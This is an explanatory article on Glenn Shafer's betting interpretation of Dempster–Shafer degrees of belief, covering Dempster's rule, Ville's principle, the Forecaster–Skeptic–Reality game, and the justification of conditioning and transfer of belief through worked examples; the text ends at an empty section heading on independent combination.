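# Glenn Shafer's betting interpretation of Dempster–Shafer degrees of belief

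## Shafer's two theories and the question left open between them

Dempster–Shafer theory is a method for measuring how strongly evidence supports a claim. Its degrees of belief resemble probabilities, except that belief in a claim and belief in its denial may add up to less than 1. The shortfall measures how much the evidence leaves open. The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). Shafer and the mathematician Vladimir Vovk later built game-theoretic probability, a theory that bases probability on a betting game between players. This project looked unrelated to Shafer's earlier work.

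Shafer's *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010), which the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* printed in 2011, connects the two theories. Its starting point is that betting can give meaning to a number in more than one way. You can offer to bet at the odds the number defines, or you can judge that no strategy for exploiting such offers will multiply the capital it risks by a large factor. Shafer argues that ordinary probabilities allow either reading, while Dempster–Shafer degrees of belief allow only the second. Those degrees of belief needed a new reading, thirty-odd years after the book, because of how they arise and what the book's critics found missing.

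### Belief functions and Dempster's rule

Suppose a friend, Betty, tells you that a limb fell on your car. You have no other evidence about the limb, and you put the probability that Betty is reliable at 0.9. If she is reliable, a limb fell. If she is unreliable, a limb may still have fallen, since unreliable people are sometimes right. Her testimony therefore justifies a degree of belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and a degree of belief of 0 that none did. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that she is unreliable, in which case her testimony is not evidence either way. Shafer (2016) points out in *Probability judgement* that this zero differs from a zero probability. A zero probability would mean you were certain that a limb fell, whereas this zero means only that Betty has given you no reason to think that none did.

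The general definition has the same two layers. Let x be a variable with known probabilities P; here x is Betty's reliability. A multivalued mapping Γ links each value of x to a set Γ(x) of possible answers to another question. For Betty, Γ(reliable) = {a limb fell} and Γ(unreliable) = {a limb fell, no limb fell}. The degree of belief in a set of answers A is then

Bel(A) = P{x : Γ(x) ⊆ A},

which is the total probability of those values of x that would guarantee A on their own. A value whose set Γ(x) reaches across both A and its denial counts for neither, and that is where the shortfall comes from. If every Γ(x) contains just one answer, there is no shortfall and Bel is an ordinary probability distribution. A function of this form is a belief function.

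Dempster's rule combines two bodies of evidence. The first has the variable x, probabilities P and mapping Γ, and the second has its own variable y, probabilities Q and mapping Δ. The rule treats x and y as independent, so the pair (x, y) has probability P(x)Q(y). Each pair allows only the answers in both Γ(x) and Δ(y), which form the set Γ(x) ∩ Δ(y). Pairs that allow no answer cannot have occurred, so the rule removes them and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. Belief in A is the total probability of the remaining pairs whose allowed answers all lie in A.

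Now let Sally, also reliable with probability 0.9, speak about the limb without having consulted Betty.

| Who is reliable | Probability before they speak | Both say a limb fell | Betty says a limb fell, Sally says none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | a limb fell | contradiction, struck out |
| Betty only | 0.09 | a limb fell | a limb fell (9/19) |
| Sally only | 0.09 | a limb fell | no limb fell (9/19) |
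| Neither | 0.01 | open | open (1/19) |

If the two witnesses agree, three of the four cases guarantee that the limb fell, and belief that it fell rises to 0.99. If they disagree, that rules out the most probable case, in which both are reliable, and leaves only 0.19 of the original probability. Dividing by 0.19 gives a belief of 9/19, about 0.47, that the limb fell and the same that it didn't, with 1/19 uncommitted. The disagreement also lowers the probability that Betty is reliable from 0.9 to 9/19.

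George Hooper, an English bishop, published the calculation for agreeing witnesses in 1699, long before Dempster and Shafer (Shafer 2016, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*). The multiplication in it is valid only if the two sources of error have nothing to do with each other. Suppose Betty and Sally each report hearing a burglar in the house. A dog could have fooled both of them, so 0.01 is too low a probability for both being wrong. Shafer's solution, which works well enough once someone has thought of the dog, is to treat whether there was a dog as a separate question. Dempster's rule can then combine three separate items (the other evidence for or against a dog, Betty's reliability, and Sally's reliability).

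### What do the numbers mean?

Dempster had called his quantities upper and lower probabilities. Shafer renamed the lower ones degrees of belief and gave them their own axioms, because he wanted a subjective theory as mathematically independent as Kolmogorov's axioms had made ordinary probability. He succeeded, but critics promptly asked what the numbers meant. Bayesians, who represent uncertainty by ordinary probabilities and update them by conditioning on new facts, have a standard answer based on betting. Giving A probability 0.9 means being willing to buy or sell, for 0.9, a ticket that pays 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. Shafer's 1976 book offered no comparable interpretation of degrees of belief.

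Peter Williams pressed the point in a 1978 review, and he and others were inclined to supply the missing betting interpretation by reading Bel(A) as the highest price at which you would buy a ticket on A, without undertaking to sell one at that price. These prices for A and for not-A can add up to less than 1, since a person who knows nothing may decline to pay for either ticket. An opponent can provably combine your offers into a sure loss for you unless your prices are lower probabilities, meaning that each is the smallest value that some set of ordinary probability distributions gives to the event. Every belief function meets this condition, but so do other functions, and Shafer conceded in *Constructive Probability* (1981) that no betting scheme seemed to single out the belief functions.

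The one-sided reading also fails when you learn something new. If you learn for certain that B is true, Dempster's rule treats this as evidence of full strength for B and gives a new degree of belief, Bel(A | B). Williams compared this with a conditional bet, a ticket on A whose price is refunded if B is false. Buying tickets on B at a rate p and conditional tickets on A at a rate q amounts to betting on A-and-B at the rate pq. So if Bel(A | B) were your rate for the conditional ticket, Bel(A and B) could never be smaller than Bel(B) × Bel(A | B).

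Belief functions can break this requirement. Suppose A and B overlap without either containing the other, and you commit half your belief to A, half to B and nothing directly to the overlap. Then Bel(B) = 1/2. Learning B turns the half that supported A into support for A-and-B, so Bel(A | B) = 1/2. Compounding the two rates gives 1/4, but Bel(A and B) was 0. Williams concluded that, given the rule of conditioning, degrees of belief cannot be interpreted as acceptable betting rates.

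Shafer rejected the demand. In his account, you judge a probability by comparing your evidence with a scale of canonical examples, simple chance set-ups that serve as a standard of strength. In the Bayesian's examples chance generates the truth, as when a die decides who wins, while in the examples for belief functions it governs the meaning of a message. Somebody draws a code at random from a known list, where code c₁ has chance p₁, code c₂ has chance p₂ and so on, then uses it to encode a true message and sends you the result. You do not know which code was used. Decoding with c₁ gives "the truth is in A₁", and decoding with c₂ gives "the truth is in A₂". You therefore commit p₁ of your belief to A₁ and p₂ to A₂, and to nothing more specific. The code corresponds to x and the decoded message to Γ(x). Betty's testimony is as strong as a message that means "a limb fell" with chance 0.9 and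 nothing with chance 0.1.

Shafer used a detective story to show how a belief function differs from a set of probabilities. Police trace a burglar to a rooming house with five roomers, and the evidence justifies a 0.95 degree of belief that one of them did it. Two roomers then produce airtight alibis. With a belief function, the 0.95 passes to the remaining three. With lower probabilities, if you have said only that the probability that one of the five is guilty is at least 0.95, the figure for the remaining three falls to zero, because the whole 0.95 may have belonged to the two now cleared. Assuming that the five were equally likely to be guilty raises the figure to about 0.92, but the result then depends on the number of roomers. With twenty roomers and nineteen alibis, the figure for the last roomer is about 0.49.

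Shafer counted this dependence on prior assumptions against lower probabilities, perhaps wrongly. When nineteen of twenty suspects turn out to be innocent, many people would begin to doubt the trace that led to the house, and a 0.95 degree of belief that the twentieth is guilty looks harsh. The belief function stays at 0.95 because an alibi for one roomer never contradicts the trace so long as another roomer remains, so Dempster's rule has no contradiction to eliminate. Anyone who uses the rule here assumes that the alibis have no bearing on whether the trace was sound. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is substantive, and a reader can't infer it from the 0.95 alone.

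Betting played only a small part in this. Shafer accepted that someone who bet at the rate Bel(A) would at least break even over a long run of such coded messages, but he called the connection between that fact and real evidence tenuous. He even wrote that "it is misleading to speak of a 'betting interpretation' of probability", though he used the term "betting interpretation" in the title of the later paper. In 1985 he and the psychologist Amos Tversky developed the comparison view further. They described the Bayesian and belief-function formalisms as two languages for probability judgement, each of which still needs a design, meaning a plan for breaking down the evidence in a given problem and combining the assessments.

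### When are two bodies of evidence independent?

The other complaint concerned the multiplication in Dempster's rule, which the book restricted to "entirely distinct" bodies of evidence, leaving the reader to decide which those were. At a meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association in 1978, Shafer presented *Two Theories of Probability*, which used the rule to assess whether the builders of his house in Kansas had begun with the room on the concrete floor or the one on the oak floor. He had five items of evidence, including attic stubs that looked like old rafters and a neighbour's recollection that the house had begun as a quarry office. Together they gave a belief of 0.98 that the concrete part came first.

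The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld replied at the same symposium with *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions* (Seidenfeld, 1981). He welcomed degrees of belief that do not add up to 1, since they let a person express ignorance about a bent coin without pretending that it is fair. But he objected to the rule of combination, asking how he could know that the stubs were independent of the neighbour's testimony. He said that Bayesian theory at least "provides the machinery for deciding whether the data are mutually independent".

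The answer matters little in that example, because Shafer gave the neighbour a weight of only 0.08, and leaving the neighbour out lowers the total only from 0.978 to 0.976. Seidenfeld gave a case in which all the relevant information is lost. Two instruments measure the same things repeatedly, and each one's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The only unknown is the correlation between the two instruments' errors. Each instrument's errors, taken alone, have the same distribution whatever the correlation is, so they support no conclusion about it. Dempster's rule therefore combines two empty belief functions into another empty one, even though anyone who looks at the same errors in pairs can learn a great deal about the correlation.

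He also saw the opposite danger, that an analyst could compute many summaries of a single series of coin tosses, treat each as a new body of evidence, and draw more evidence from the series than it contains.

Shafer could fairly say that the instruments fall outside the rule's scope, because the book limited the rule's statistical uses to physically independent observations, and errors that may be correlated hardly qualify. Seidenfeld acknowledged that restriction. The example shows how much depends on it, since applying the rule to the wrong division of the evidence can destroy all the information in the evidence. A user therefore needs some way to recognise the right division. Outside statistics, in examples such as the stubs and the neighbours, the book offered only intuition.

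In a footnote to *Constructive Probability*, Shafer replied, "What machinery?" Probability theory defines two events as independent if the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities. But a Bayesian can check this equation only after constructing a joint distribution for the evidence, which itself requires judgement. Shafer took this further in two papers, from 1982 and 1985, on the history and meaning of conditioning. He argued that a Bayesian who learns B and moves to the conditional probability of A is already assuming that learning B was independent of the uncertainties in a bet on A that is called off if B fails. He wrote in his memoir that the machinery "does not tell us whether to make the judgement."

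This defence puts the two theories on an equal footing, and it seems right that both need judgement. It is less helpful to a user of Dempster's rule who asks what the judgement is about. "These uncertainties are unrelated" describes a feeling of having sorted the problem out properly, but a critic who disagrees about the dog or the alibis would want to know what claim is in dispute.

### From probability trees to a betting game

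Researchers in artificial intelligence took up belief functions in 1981, before the philosophy had been worked out, and one of them, Jeff Barnett, gave the Dempster–Shafer theory its name. Shafer, meanwhile, was turning to the foundations of probability. His study of Bayes had convinced him that these should include the order in which things happen and in which people learn of them. Kolmogorov's axioms start from a fixed space of outcomes, with time added as an extra. Shafer proposed to start instead from a probability tree, whose branches show what may happen next at each point and with what probability.

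A tree of this kind is also a sequence of opportunities to bet. By the mid-1980s Shafer was connecting it to the world through the principle that no strategy for betting at the odds in the tree will make a large gain. He called this the principle of the excluded gambling strategy, and the later paper's argument relies on a sharper form of it, Ville's principle. He described this view in a 1990 article, "The unity and diversity of probability". In January 1992 Vovk wrote to him from Moscow that they seemed to be moving in the same direction, and enclosed a paper that Shafer remembers as "obviously brilliant and totally mystifying".

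By 1995 Vovk had replaced the trees with games. In the usual version, Forecaster sets prices, Skeptic decides which bets to make at those prices, and Reality decides the outcomes. Forecaster may choose each price as play goes on, so nobody has to fix a complete probability distribution in advance. Shafer and Vovk published the theory in 2001 as *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!* Shafer had stopped working on belief functions by then, feeling he had said what he had to say about them.

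In Shafer's older theory, you "continue to believe" the chances with which the sender drew the code after you receive the coded message, but this phrase still lacked an explanation. The idea comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher. In his fiducial argument, Fisher kept the probabilities for an error of measurement after the measurement was made and turned them into probabilities for the quantity measured. Shafer takes the same step in a footnote to the 1981 essay, where he says only that it remains natural to use the old chances once the message has arrived, and admits that one might refuse.

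Before the message comes, a chance of 0.9 has a familiar meaning, that the code would come up about nine times in ten over many such draws. Once a particular text has arrived, repetition no longer helps to interpret the number, because a new draw from the same list could produce a different text and with it a different belief function. The same holds for Betty once she has spoken about this limb and this car. Dempster's rule requires her 0.9 to remain valid after both her own statement and Sally's agreement with it, and people who apply the rule are asserting that it does. This leaves open what exactly they continue to believe about that probability.

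## Ville's principle and the case for conditioning

If you give Betty a 0.9 probability of being reliable and she turns out to be unreliable, you weren't necessarily wrong, since you gave that a probability of 0.1. To explain what people believe when they keep such a probability, Shafer first needs to say how events can count as evidence against a probability. He begins with probabilities close to 0.

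Cournot's principle is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Antoine Augustin Cournot wrote in 1843 that this idea alone gives substance to the mathematics of probability. Shafer (2008), in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, traces the idea through later mathematicians. Émile Borel called it the only law of chance and proposed treating events with probability below one in a million as impossible on the human scale, and those below 10⁻⁵⁰ as impossible on the cosmic scale. Andrei Kolmogorov gave a version of the principle in 1933, in the book that contains his axioms.

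The words "singled out in advance" are essential. In a lottery with ten million tickets, some ticket will win, even though each has a chance of only one in ten million. The principle applies only to a ticket you name before the draw. If you could pick the improbable event afterwards, you could use any result to reject any probabilities.

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville restated the idea in terms of gambling. Ville's principle is that a betting strategy will not multiply the capital it risks by a large factor. A gambler who doubles the stake after every loss nearly always finishes one unit ahead, but that gain is tiny compared with the capital at risk, because a long losing streak would force the gambler to borrow enormous sums. In Ville's strategies, the gambler starts with a fixed capital, say 1, and never makes a bet that could lead to debt.

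### From improbable events to unsuccessful bets

When probabilities are available for everything that might happen, the two principles are equivalent. Suppose an event E has probability 0.01. A ticket that pays 1 if E happens costs 0.01, so a capital of 1 buys 100 tickets and becomes 100 if E happens. Anyone who denies that a strategy will multiply its capital by 100 must then deny that E will happen.

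The other direction uses Markov's inequality. If you start with 1 and bet at fair prices, your expected final capital is 1. If the probability of finishing with 1/α or more were greater than α, those outcomes alone would contribute more than α × 1/α = 1 to the expected value, and the other outcomes couldn't offset the excess because your capital is never negative. So a strategy multiplies its capital by 1/α or more with probability at most α. For example, multiplying it by 100 or more has probability at most 0.01.

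A bet also grades the evidence, which a single improbable event can't do. Let P(y) be the probability of outcome y, and let S(y) be what a bet costing 1 pays if y occurs. The price is fair, so the products S(y)P(y) add up to 1. They are never negative either, so they form a probability distribution of their own. Call it Q. Then

S(y) = Q(y)/P(y).

Statisticians call this quantity a likelihood ratio and use it to compare how well two distributions predicted an outcome. Shafer (2021) points out in *Testing by betting* that betting against P means backing some rival Q, whether or not the bettor had one in mind.

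In *What is Game-Theoretic Statistics?*, Shafer (2025) gives the example of tossing a coin until the first head. Under P the coin is fair, but you suspect that heads has a probability of only 1/10, and you bet accordingly. Each tail multiplies your capital by 9/5, and the head that ends the game divides it by 5. If the head comes on the first toss, you end with 0.2 times your starting capital. If it comes on the tenth, you end with about 40 times your starting capital, which is strong evidence against a fair coin.

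Ville's principle applies more widely than Cournot's because it needs only prices. Suppose a weather forecaster decides each morning, on a whim, whether to give probabilities for rain or for the temperature at ten o'clock. To apply Cournot's principle to a year of these forecasts, you would need the probability of some event covering the whole year. That probability depends on what the forecaster would have announced if the weather had been different, which nobody knows. But you can bet each day at the prices the forecaster announces, carry your capital forward, and see whether it has grown a thousandfold by the end of the year.

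The forecaster doesn't even have to give probabilities. *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting* (Shafer 2023) allows a forecast to be a single estimate, at which you may buy or sell, or two prices, one for buying and a lower one for selling.

### The forecasting game

Shafer and Vovk's game between Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality makes this kind of betting exact. The players see each other's moves, and Skeptic starts with capital K₀ = 1. In round n:

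1. Forecaster announces a price pₙ between 0 and 1 for a ticket on some event.
2. Skeptic chooses a number sₙ of tickets to buy. A negative number means selling.
3. Reality announces yₙ, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.
4. Skeptic's capital becomes Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

Skeptic must stay solvent whatever Reality does. If the event happens, each ticket bought gains 1 − p, and if it fails, each ticket loses p. With capital K before the bet, Skeptic can therefore afford any s for which

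−K/(1 − p) ≤ s ≤ K/p.

The preprint of *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* swaps these two bounds. The difference is serious when p is far from one half. At a price of 0.9, a Skeptic with capital 1 can afford at most 1.11 tickets. The swapped bounds would permit buying 10, which would lose 9 if the event failed.

The game has its own law of large numbers. If play lasts 1,000 rounds, Skeptic can guarantee that either the proportion of events that happen is within 0.1 of the average price or Skeptic's final capital is at least 10. This holds even if Forecaster and Reality work together against Skeptic.

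A short calculation proves it. Let dₙ = yₙ − pₙ be the error in round n, and let Dₙ be the sum of the errors so far. Skeptic buys sₙ = 2Dₙ₋₁/1,000 tickets, so that the bet grows as the errors pile up on one side. Since Dₙ² exceeds Dₙ₋₁² by 2Dₙ₋₁dₙ + dₙ², Skeptic's capital after n rounds is

Kₙ = 1 + (Dₙ² − d₁² − … − dₙ²)/1,000.

No squared error exceeds 1, so the capital never falls below 0 during the 1,000 rounds and ends at D²/1,000 or more, where D is the final sum. If the proportion differs from the average price by 0.1 or more, the absolute value of D is at least 100 and the final capital is at least 10.

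By Ville's principle, Skeptic will not multiply the capital by a large factor, so you expect the proportion to stay close to the average price. Ten is not a very large factor, but a longer game allows larger ones. In the version with infinitely many rounds, either the average error tends to 0 or Skeptic's capital grows without limit.

Ville's own strategy for a fair coin is to bet as if the coin had an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. After 100 tosses, a starting capital of 1 becomes about 0.12 if there are 50 heads, 0.91 if there are 60, and 427 if there are 70.

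This use of capital as a measure of evidence grew into a proposal for statistics in general, which Shafer calls testing by betting. In 2021 he suggested that researchers report the factor by which a bet against a hypothesis multiplied its stake, now often called an e-value, instead of a p-value. A p-value is the probability, under the hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In *ERCIM News* in July 2026, Shafer also restricted Cournot's principle. Under his restricted version, you may predict that a forecaster will withstand a betting strategy if the forecaster has consistently withstood similar strategies.

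### Offering a bet and judging that it cannot be beaten

Beginning in the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the standard form of the Bayesian view that a probability is your own price for a ticket. In de Finetti's game you are Forecaster, and an opponent looks for a combination of your offers that makes you lose whatever happens. Your prices are coherent if no such combination exists, and coherence is the theory's only requirement.

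Coherent prices can still be terrible forecasts. Suppose a forecaster in a desert town gives rain a probability of 0.9 every day, and dry weather 0.1. These prices are coherent, because no combination of bets on one day's weather guarantees a profit. But a Skeptic who spends a tenth of the current capital on dry weather each morning will multiply it by 1.9 on every dry day, and by more than 600 in ten dry days. De Finetti would expect a sensible person to revise the forecast long before then, but coherence alone doesn't require it.

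On the Ville interpretation, probabilities get their meaning from predictions of the kind Ville's principle makes, so the ten dry days count directly against the forecaster. A bettor beats the probabilities by multiplying the capital risked by a large factor while betting at the prices they set, as this Skeptic did. Someone who asserts probabilities in Ville's sense is judging that nobody will beat them with the information at hand.

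This judgement doesn't commit you to any bets. You may think 0.9 is a good price given what you know and still refuse to trade with a stranger who might know more. Shafer, Peter Gillett and Richard Scherl had already taken this approach in a 2003 article. According to the summary in the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers*, they asked whether a person believes he can make a lot of money at given prices, rather than whether he is willing to pay them.

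De Finetti answered Cournot in a French text of 1955, which Shafer translates in *Betting interpretations of probability* (2010). De Finetti agreed that you should act as if an event of extremely small probability will not happen, but called this a tautology. If your probability for an event is the sacrifice you would make to protect yourself against it, then calling that probability tiny already means that you will hardly bother with protection. The reply is consistent, but it makes the principle a statement about you, whereas Shafer wants a claim that events can discredit.

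### Why learning A changes the price of B

Conditioning is the rule that when you learn A, you replace P(B) with P(A and B)/P(A). If P(A) = 0.5 and P(A and B) = 0.3, the new probability of B is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

Abraham De Moivre justified the rule in 1738 by treating an event's probability as the value of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Suppose a ticket on A is worth 0.5, and a ticket on B will be worth 0.6 once A has happened. To receive 1 if both happen, you can buy six tenths of a ticket on A for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If A happens, this pays 0.6, which you then spend on a ticket on B. A ticket on "A and B" must therefore be worth 0.3, and in general P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Dividing by P(A) gives the rule. De Moivre did not explain what "value" means, and he assumed that B would have a definite value once A had happened.

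De Finetti replaced value with the prices you offer, including a price for the kind of conditional ticket Williams used, here a ticket on B that is refunded if A fails. Suppose tickets pay 1, and you quote 0.5 for A, 0.3 for "A and B", and 0.7 for the refundable ticket. An opponent sells you ten refundable tickets for 7 and seven tickets on A for 3.5, and buys ten tickets on "A and B" from you for 3. If A fails, the opponent refunds the 7 and makes a profit of 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. If A happens, the payments on B cancel and the opponent pays you 7 for the tickets on A, so the profit is 10.5 − 7 − 3 = 0.5. If you keep the other two prices, only a price of 0.6 for the refundable ticket protects you from a sure loss.

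But you quote all these prices before anyone knows whether A is true. The argument shows what a refundable ticket should cost today. Concluding that you should charge the same for an ordinary ticket on B tomorrow, when you have learned A, requires a further step. You could justify that step by announcing today what you will charge tomorrow, provided everyone has agreed beforehand on what you might learn by then, but people seldom have such an agreement when they receive news.

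Suppose that nobody will beat the prices 0.5 for A and 0.3 for "A and B", and that you have just learned A and nothing more. Shafer claims that you can now add 0.6 as a price for B and that nobody will beat the enlarged set of prices either. To prove this, he takes any strategy that bets on B at the new price and constructs another that gets the same result using only the original prices.

Suppose the first strategy is to wait for A and then buy ten tickets on B at 0.6 each. The substitute is to start by buying ten tickets on "A and B" for a total of 3 and selling six tickets on A for a total of 3, which costs nothing overall.

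| What happens | Bought 10 on "A and B" and sold 6 on A at the start | Buys 10 on B at 0.6 after learning A |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 0 | 0 (no bet) |
| A happens, B fails | −6 | −6 |
| A and B both happen | +4 | +4 |

The same replacement works for any number of tickets, including a negative number for a strategy that sells. The two strategies finish with the same capital in every case, so the substitute stays solvent if the first one does. If the first strategy multiplied its capital by a large factor, the substitute would too, and it would then have beaten the original prices, which by assumption nobody does.

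Any other price for B would let Skeptic profit without risking a loss. For example, if the price after A were 0.7, he could take the position in the middle column and then sell ten tickets on B once A was known. He would gain 1 if A happened and lose nothing otherwise, and he could make the bet as large as he liked.

### What "nothing more" requires

The substitute strategy requires knowing at the start how many tickets on B the first strategy will buy later. This is possible if the later purchase depends only on A, but not if it also depends on something else learned along with A.

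Suppose you learn of A from a messenger who reports it only when B has failed. A bettor who has noticed this can sell ten tickets on B at 0.6 whenever the messenger arrives, and gain 6 each time. The substitute cannot match this, because it requires selling ten tickets on "A and B" and buying six on A at the start, which loses 4 whenever both events happen. In that case the messenger does not come, and the first strategy makes no bet. The price of 0.6 is then easy to beat, even though the original prices may be good.

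Shafer concedes that in practice "you always learn more than A." You also learn who told you, when, and perhaps how nervous they seemed. When you condition on A, you judge that none of this would help a strategy beat the probabilities. Shafer argued in reply to Seidenfeld that you cannot get this judgement of irrelevance from probability theory.

In Shafer's account, "A and nothing more" makes sense without an advance agreement about what you might learn, which he counts as an advantage over de Finetti's. That seems right, but it means you judge what counts as "nothing more" after the event, when it is tempting to call an awkward detail irrelevant. A critic who thinks the messenger's habits matter can at least dispute that judgement by describing a strategy that exploits them.

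### A single probability of 0.6

The argument for conditioning concerns strategies that multiply capital by a large factor, but no strategy in the example can do this. The cheapest outcome to bet on is A without B, which costs 0.2, so a single play can multiply capital by at most 5. With a price of 0.6 for B, the most you can achieve is a factor of 2.5, by betting everything against B. Ville's principle therefore has almost no implications for prices like these on their own.

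*A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* acknowledges that a single probability close to neither 0 nor 1 gets its meaning from its place in a run of similar bets. If Forecaster announces 0.6 a hundred times and the event happens only 40 times, a Skeptic who bet throughout as if the probability were 0.4 has multiplied the initial capital by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Each forecast contributes to this result, but the result could not refute any single one.

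Within an agreed run, good prices can be surprisingly easy to find. Suppose Skeptic must reveal, before each price is set, how many tickets he will buy at every possible price, and that this number changes continuously with the price. If Skeptic would buy at every price, Forecaster announces 1. If Skeptic would sell at every price, Forecaster announces 0. Otherwise there is a price at which Skeptic does not bet, and Forecaster announces that price. In all three cases, Skeptic makes no money, whatever Reality does. Shafer concludes that such step-by-step forecasts are useful but that we learn nothing from them about the phenomena behind the outcomes.

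The difficulty is greater for an isolated event, because people can place it in different runs. Betty's report about the limb belongs with everything else she has told you, but also with what neighbours say about parked cars and with what people report after a storm. You might get 0.9 from the first run and a lower number from the others. Shafer thinks that choosing between these runs requires weighing evidence, and that no forecasting game can replace that judgment.

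## Belief functions as claims that certain bets cannot be beaten

Anyone who applies Dempster's rule continues to use 0.9 as the probability that Betty is reliable after hearing what she says. In Ville's terms, they judge that a bettor who has heard her and bets on her reliability at the corresponding odds still won't multiply the capital risked by a large factor. In *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief*, Shafer bases four operations on judgements of this kind: transfer of belief, conditioning, independent combination and Dempster's rule.

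### Transfer of belief

Transfer of belief is the step from probabilities about a witness to degrees of belief about what the witness reports. Shafer illustrated it in 2008 by asking how much Glenn paid towards the coffee. The possible answers are nothing, $1 and $5, and Bill says $5. Bill is precise with probability 0.7, in which case Glenn paid $5; approximate with probability 0.2, in which case Glenn paid $1 or $5; and unreliable with probability 0.1, in which case Glenn may have paid any of the three amounts. These probabilities give a belief of 0.7 that Glenn paid $5 and 0.9 that he paid something.

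The judgement of irrelevance here is that hearing what Bill said would not help anyone beat the probabilities for his precision. This judgement concerns bets on Bill, and extending it to bets on Glenn takes a short argument.

Let X be the variable with known probabilities. If Γ(X) ⊆ A, then A is true, so a ticket on A pays whenever a ticket on the event "Γ(X) ⊆ A" pays, and perhaps at other times too. The fair price of a ticket on "Γ(X) ⊆ A" is its probability, which is Bel(A). Betty's report of the limb can be used to compare two people who each sell one ticket at that price.

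| What is true | Sells "a limb fell" at 0.9 | Sells "Betty is reliable" at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Betty is reliable, and a limb fell | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Betty is unreliable, but a limb fell | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Betty is unreliable, and no limb fell | +0.9 | +0.9 |

The person selling tickets on the limb never does better than the person selling tickets on Betty. This remains true over many rounds if both always sell the same number of tickets. If the limb seller stays solvent, so does the Betty seller, and if the limb seller multiplied the initial capital by a large factor, the Betty seller would too. But the Betty seller is betting at the probabilities for X, which by assumption nobody beats. So no strategy of selling tickets on A at Bel(A) will multiply its capital by a large factor. (Over many rounds a seller can also react to earlier results, so the judgement of irrelevance has to cover those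 results as well.)

The argument gives no such protection against buyers. Suppose Betty was reliable exactly nine times in ten, but a limb had fallen every time she said so, because she happened to be right even when she was unreliable. A buyer who staked all their capital at 0.9 on each of a hundred such reports in turn would multiply it by (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 37,600.

The preprint reverses this and describes the strategy that will not succeed as buying tickets on A. The wording may come from taking the believer's side of the bet. In a June 2010 talk, Shafer listed "It is safe to offer the bets" among the ways to interpret a forecaster's prices. If you offer to buy tickets at Bel(A), the people who accept are sellers, and the proof shows that they won't get rich at your expense, so you can safely buy.

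Applying the same proof to not-A gives a second price, because selling a ticket on not-A at Bel(not-A) has the same result as buying a ticket on A at 1 − Bel(not-A). A belief function therefore works like a forecast with two prices. In Betty's case, Skeptic can sell tickets on A at 0.9 or buy them at 1, though no buyer can gain at 1.

### When the report is evidence about the witness

What Betty says can be very relevant to whether she is reliable. Suppose limbs fall on 1% of days and her reliability does not depend on the weather. When she is unreliable, she says "limb" half the time, whether or not one has fallen. Over 10,000 days, she is reliable on 9,000 and correctly reports a limb on 90 of them. On the other 1,000 days, she reports a limb 500 times and is right by luck 5 times. So 95 of her 590 reports of a limb are true, or about 16%.

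A bettor who knows this can sell tickets on "a limb fell" at 0.9 whenever the witness reports one. If he sells one ticket for each unit of his current capital, his capital is multiplied by 1.9 when no limb fell and by 0.9 when one did. After ten reports, two of them true, it has grown by a factor of about 138. The belief of 0.9 is easy to beat because limbs rarely fall, so a report that one fell is often a sign that the witness is unreliable that day.

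You could try to repair this by treating the 1% as a separate body of evidence and combining it with her testimony by Dempster's rule. Belief that a limb fell then drops to about 0.09, which is too low. The rule removes the case in which Betty is reliable and no limb fell, but otherwise keeps the original probabilities. That would be right if an unreliable Betty always said "limb". Since she says it only half the time, her report counts somewhat in her favour. To reach 16%, you need information about her habits as well as the weather.

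### Conditioning

Some reports rule out a possibility you had considered about the witness. In another of Shafer's examples, Tom has the same three probabilities as Bill but says that Glenn paid $10, which is not among the possible amounts, so Tom can't have been precise. If he was approximate, Glenn paid $5, and if he was unreliable, Glenn may have paid any of the possible amounts. These two cases had probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and dividing each by their sum gives a belief of 2/3 that Glenn paid $5.

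The judgement is that, apart from ruling out precision, Tom's statement would not help anyone beat the probabilities for him. The argument that justified ordinary conditioning then applies, because a bettor who waits for Tom to speak can do nothing he couldn't have done at the original prices. But the judgement is demanding, because the ratio of 2 to 1 between "approximate" and "unreliable" stays the same only if Tom is equally likely to say "ten dollars" in either condition.

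This bears on Williams's objection that degrees of belief cannot be betting rates. In the example that divided belief equally between A and B, someone who sells tickets on B at 1/2, and then tickets on A at 1/2 whenever B happens, can in effect sell tickets on A-and-B at 1/4. This will make the seller rich if A and B hardly ever happen together. But in that case, once you learn B, you know that A is almost certainly false, so the half of your belief supporting A was misplaced. The news was relevant, and the new price was therefore unjustified. If the news really was irrelevant, the price is safe. This is consistent with your earlier belief of 0 in A-and-B, because you had not yet judged what learning B would mean.

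Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), used an old puzzle to show how the same mistake arises with ordinary probabilities. One of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed, and Art gives each a probability of 1/3. A guard who may not tell Art whether Art will be executed agrees to name another prisoner who will go free, and names Carl. If Art conditions on "Carl will go free", his probability of being executed rises to 1/2, and it would have risen just as much if the guard had named Bob. Yet over many repetitions Art would be executed only a third of the time, however the guard chooses between Bob and Carl when both will go free. Someone who bet against Art's execution at even odds after every report would win two bets in three.

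Shafer argued in 1992 that conditioning can be persuasive when the choice of information has no systematic bias. He wanted to define this condition more precisely, but the only obvious way was to specify a random mechanism for choosing the information, which nobody has in everyday problems. Ville's principle offers another way, in which bias in the guard's reports matters if a betting strategy could exploit it. A critic can show that the bias matters by describing such a strategy.

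### Independent combination and Dempster's rule

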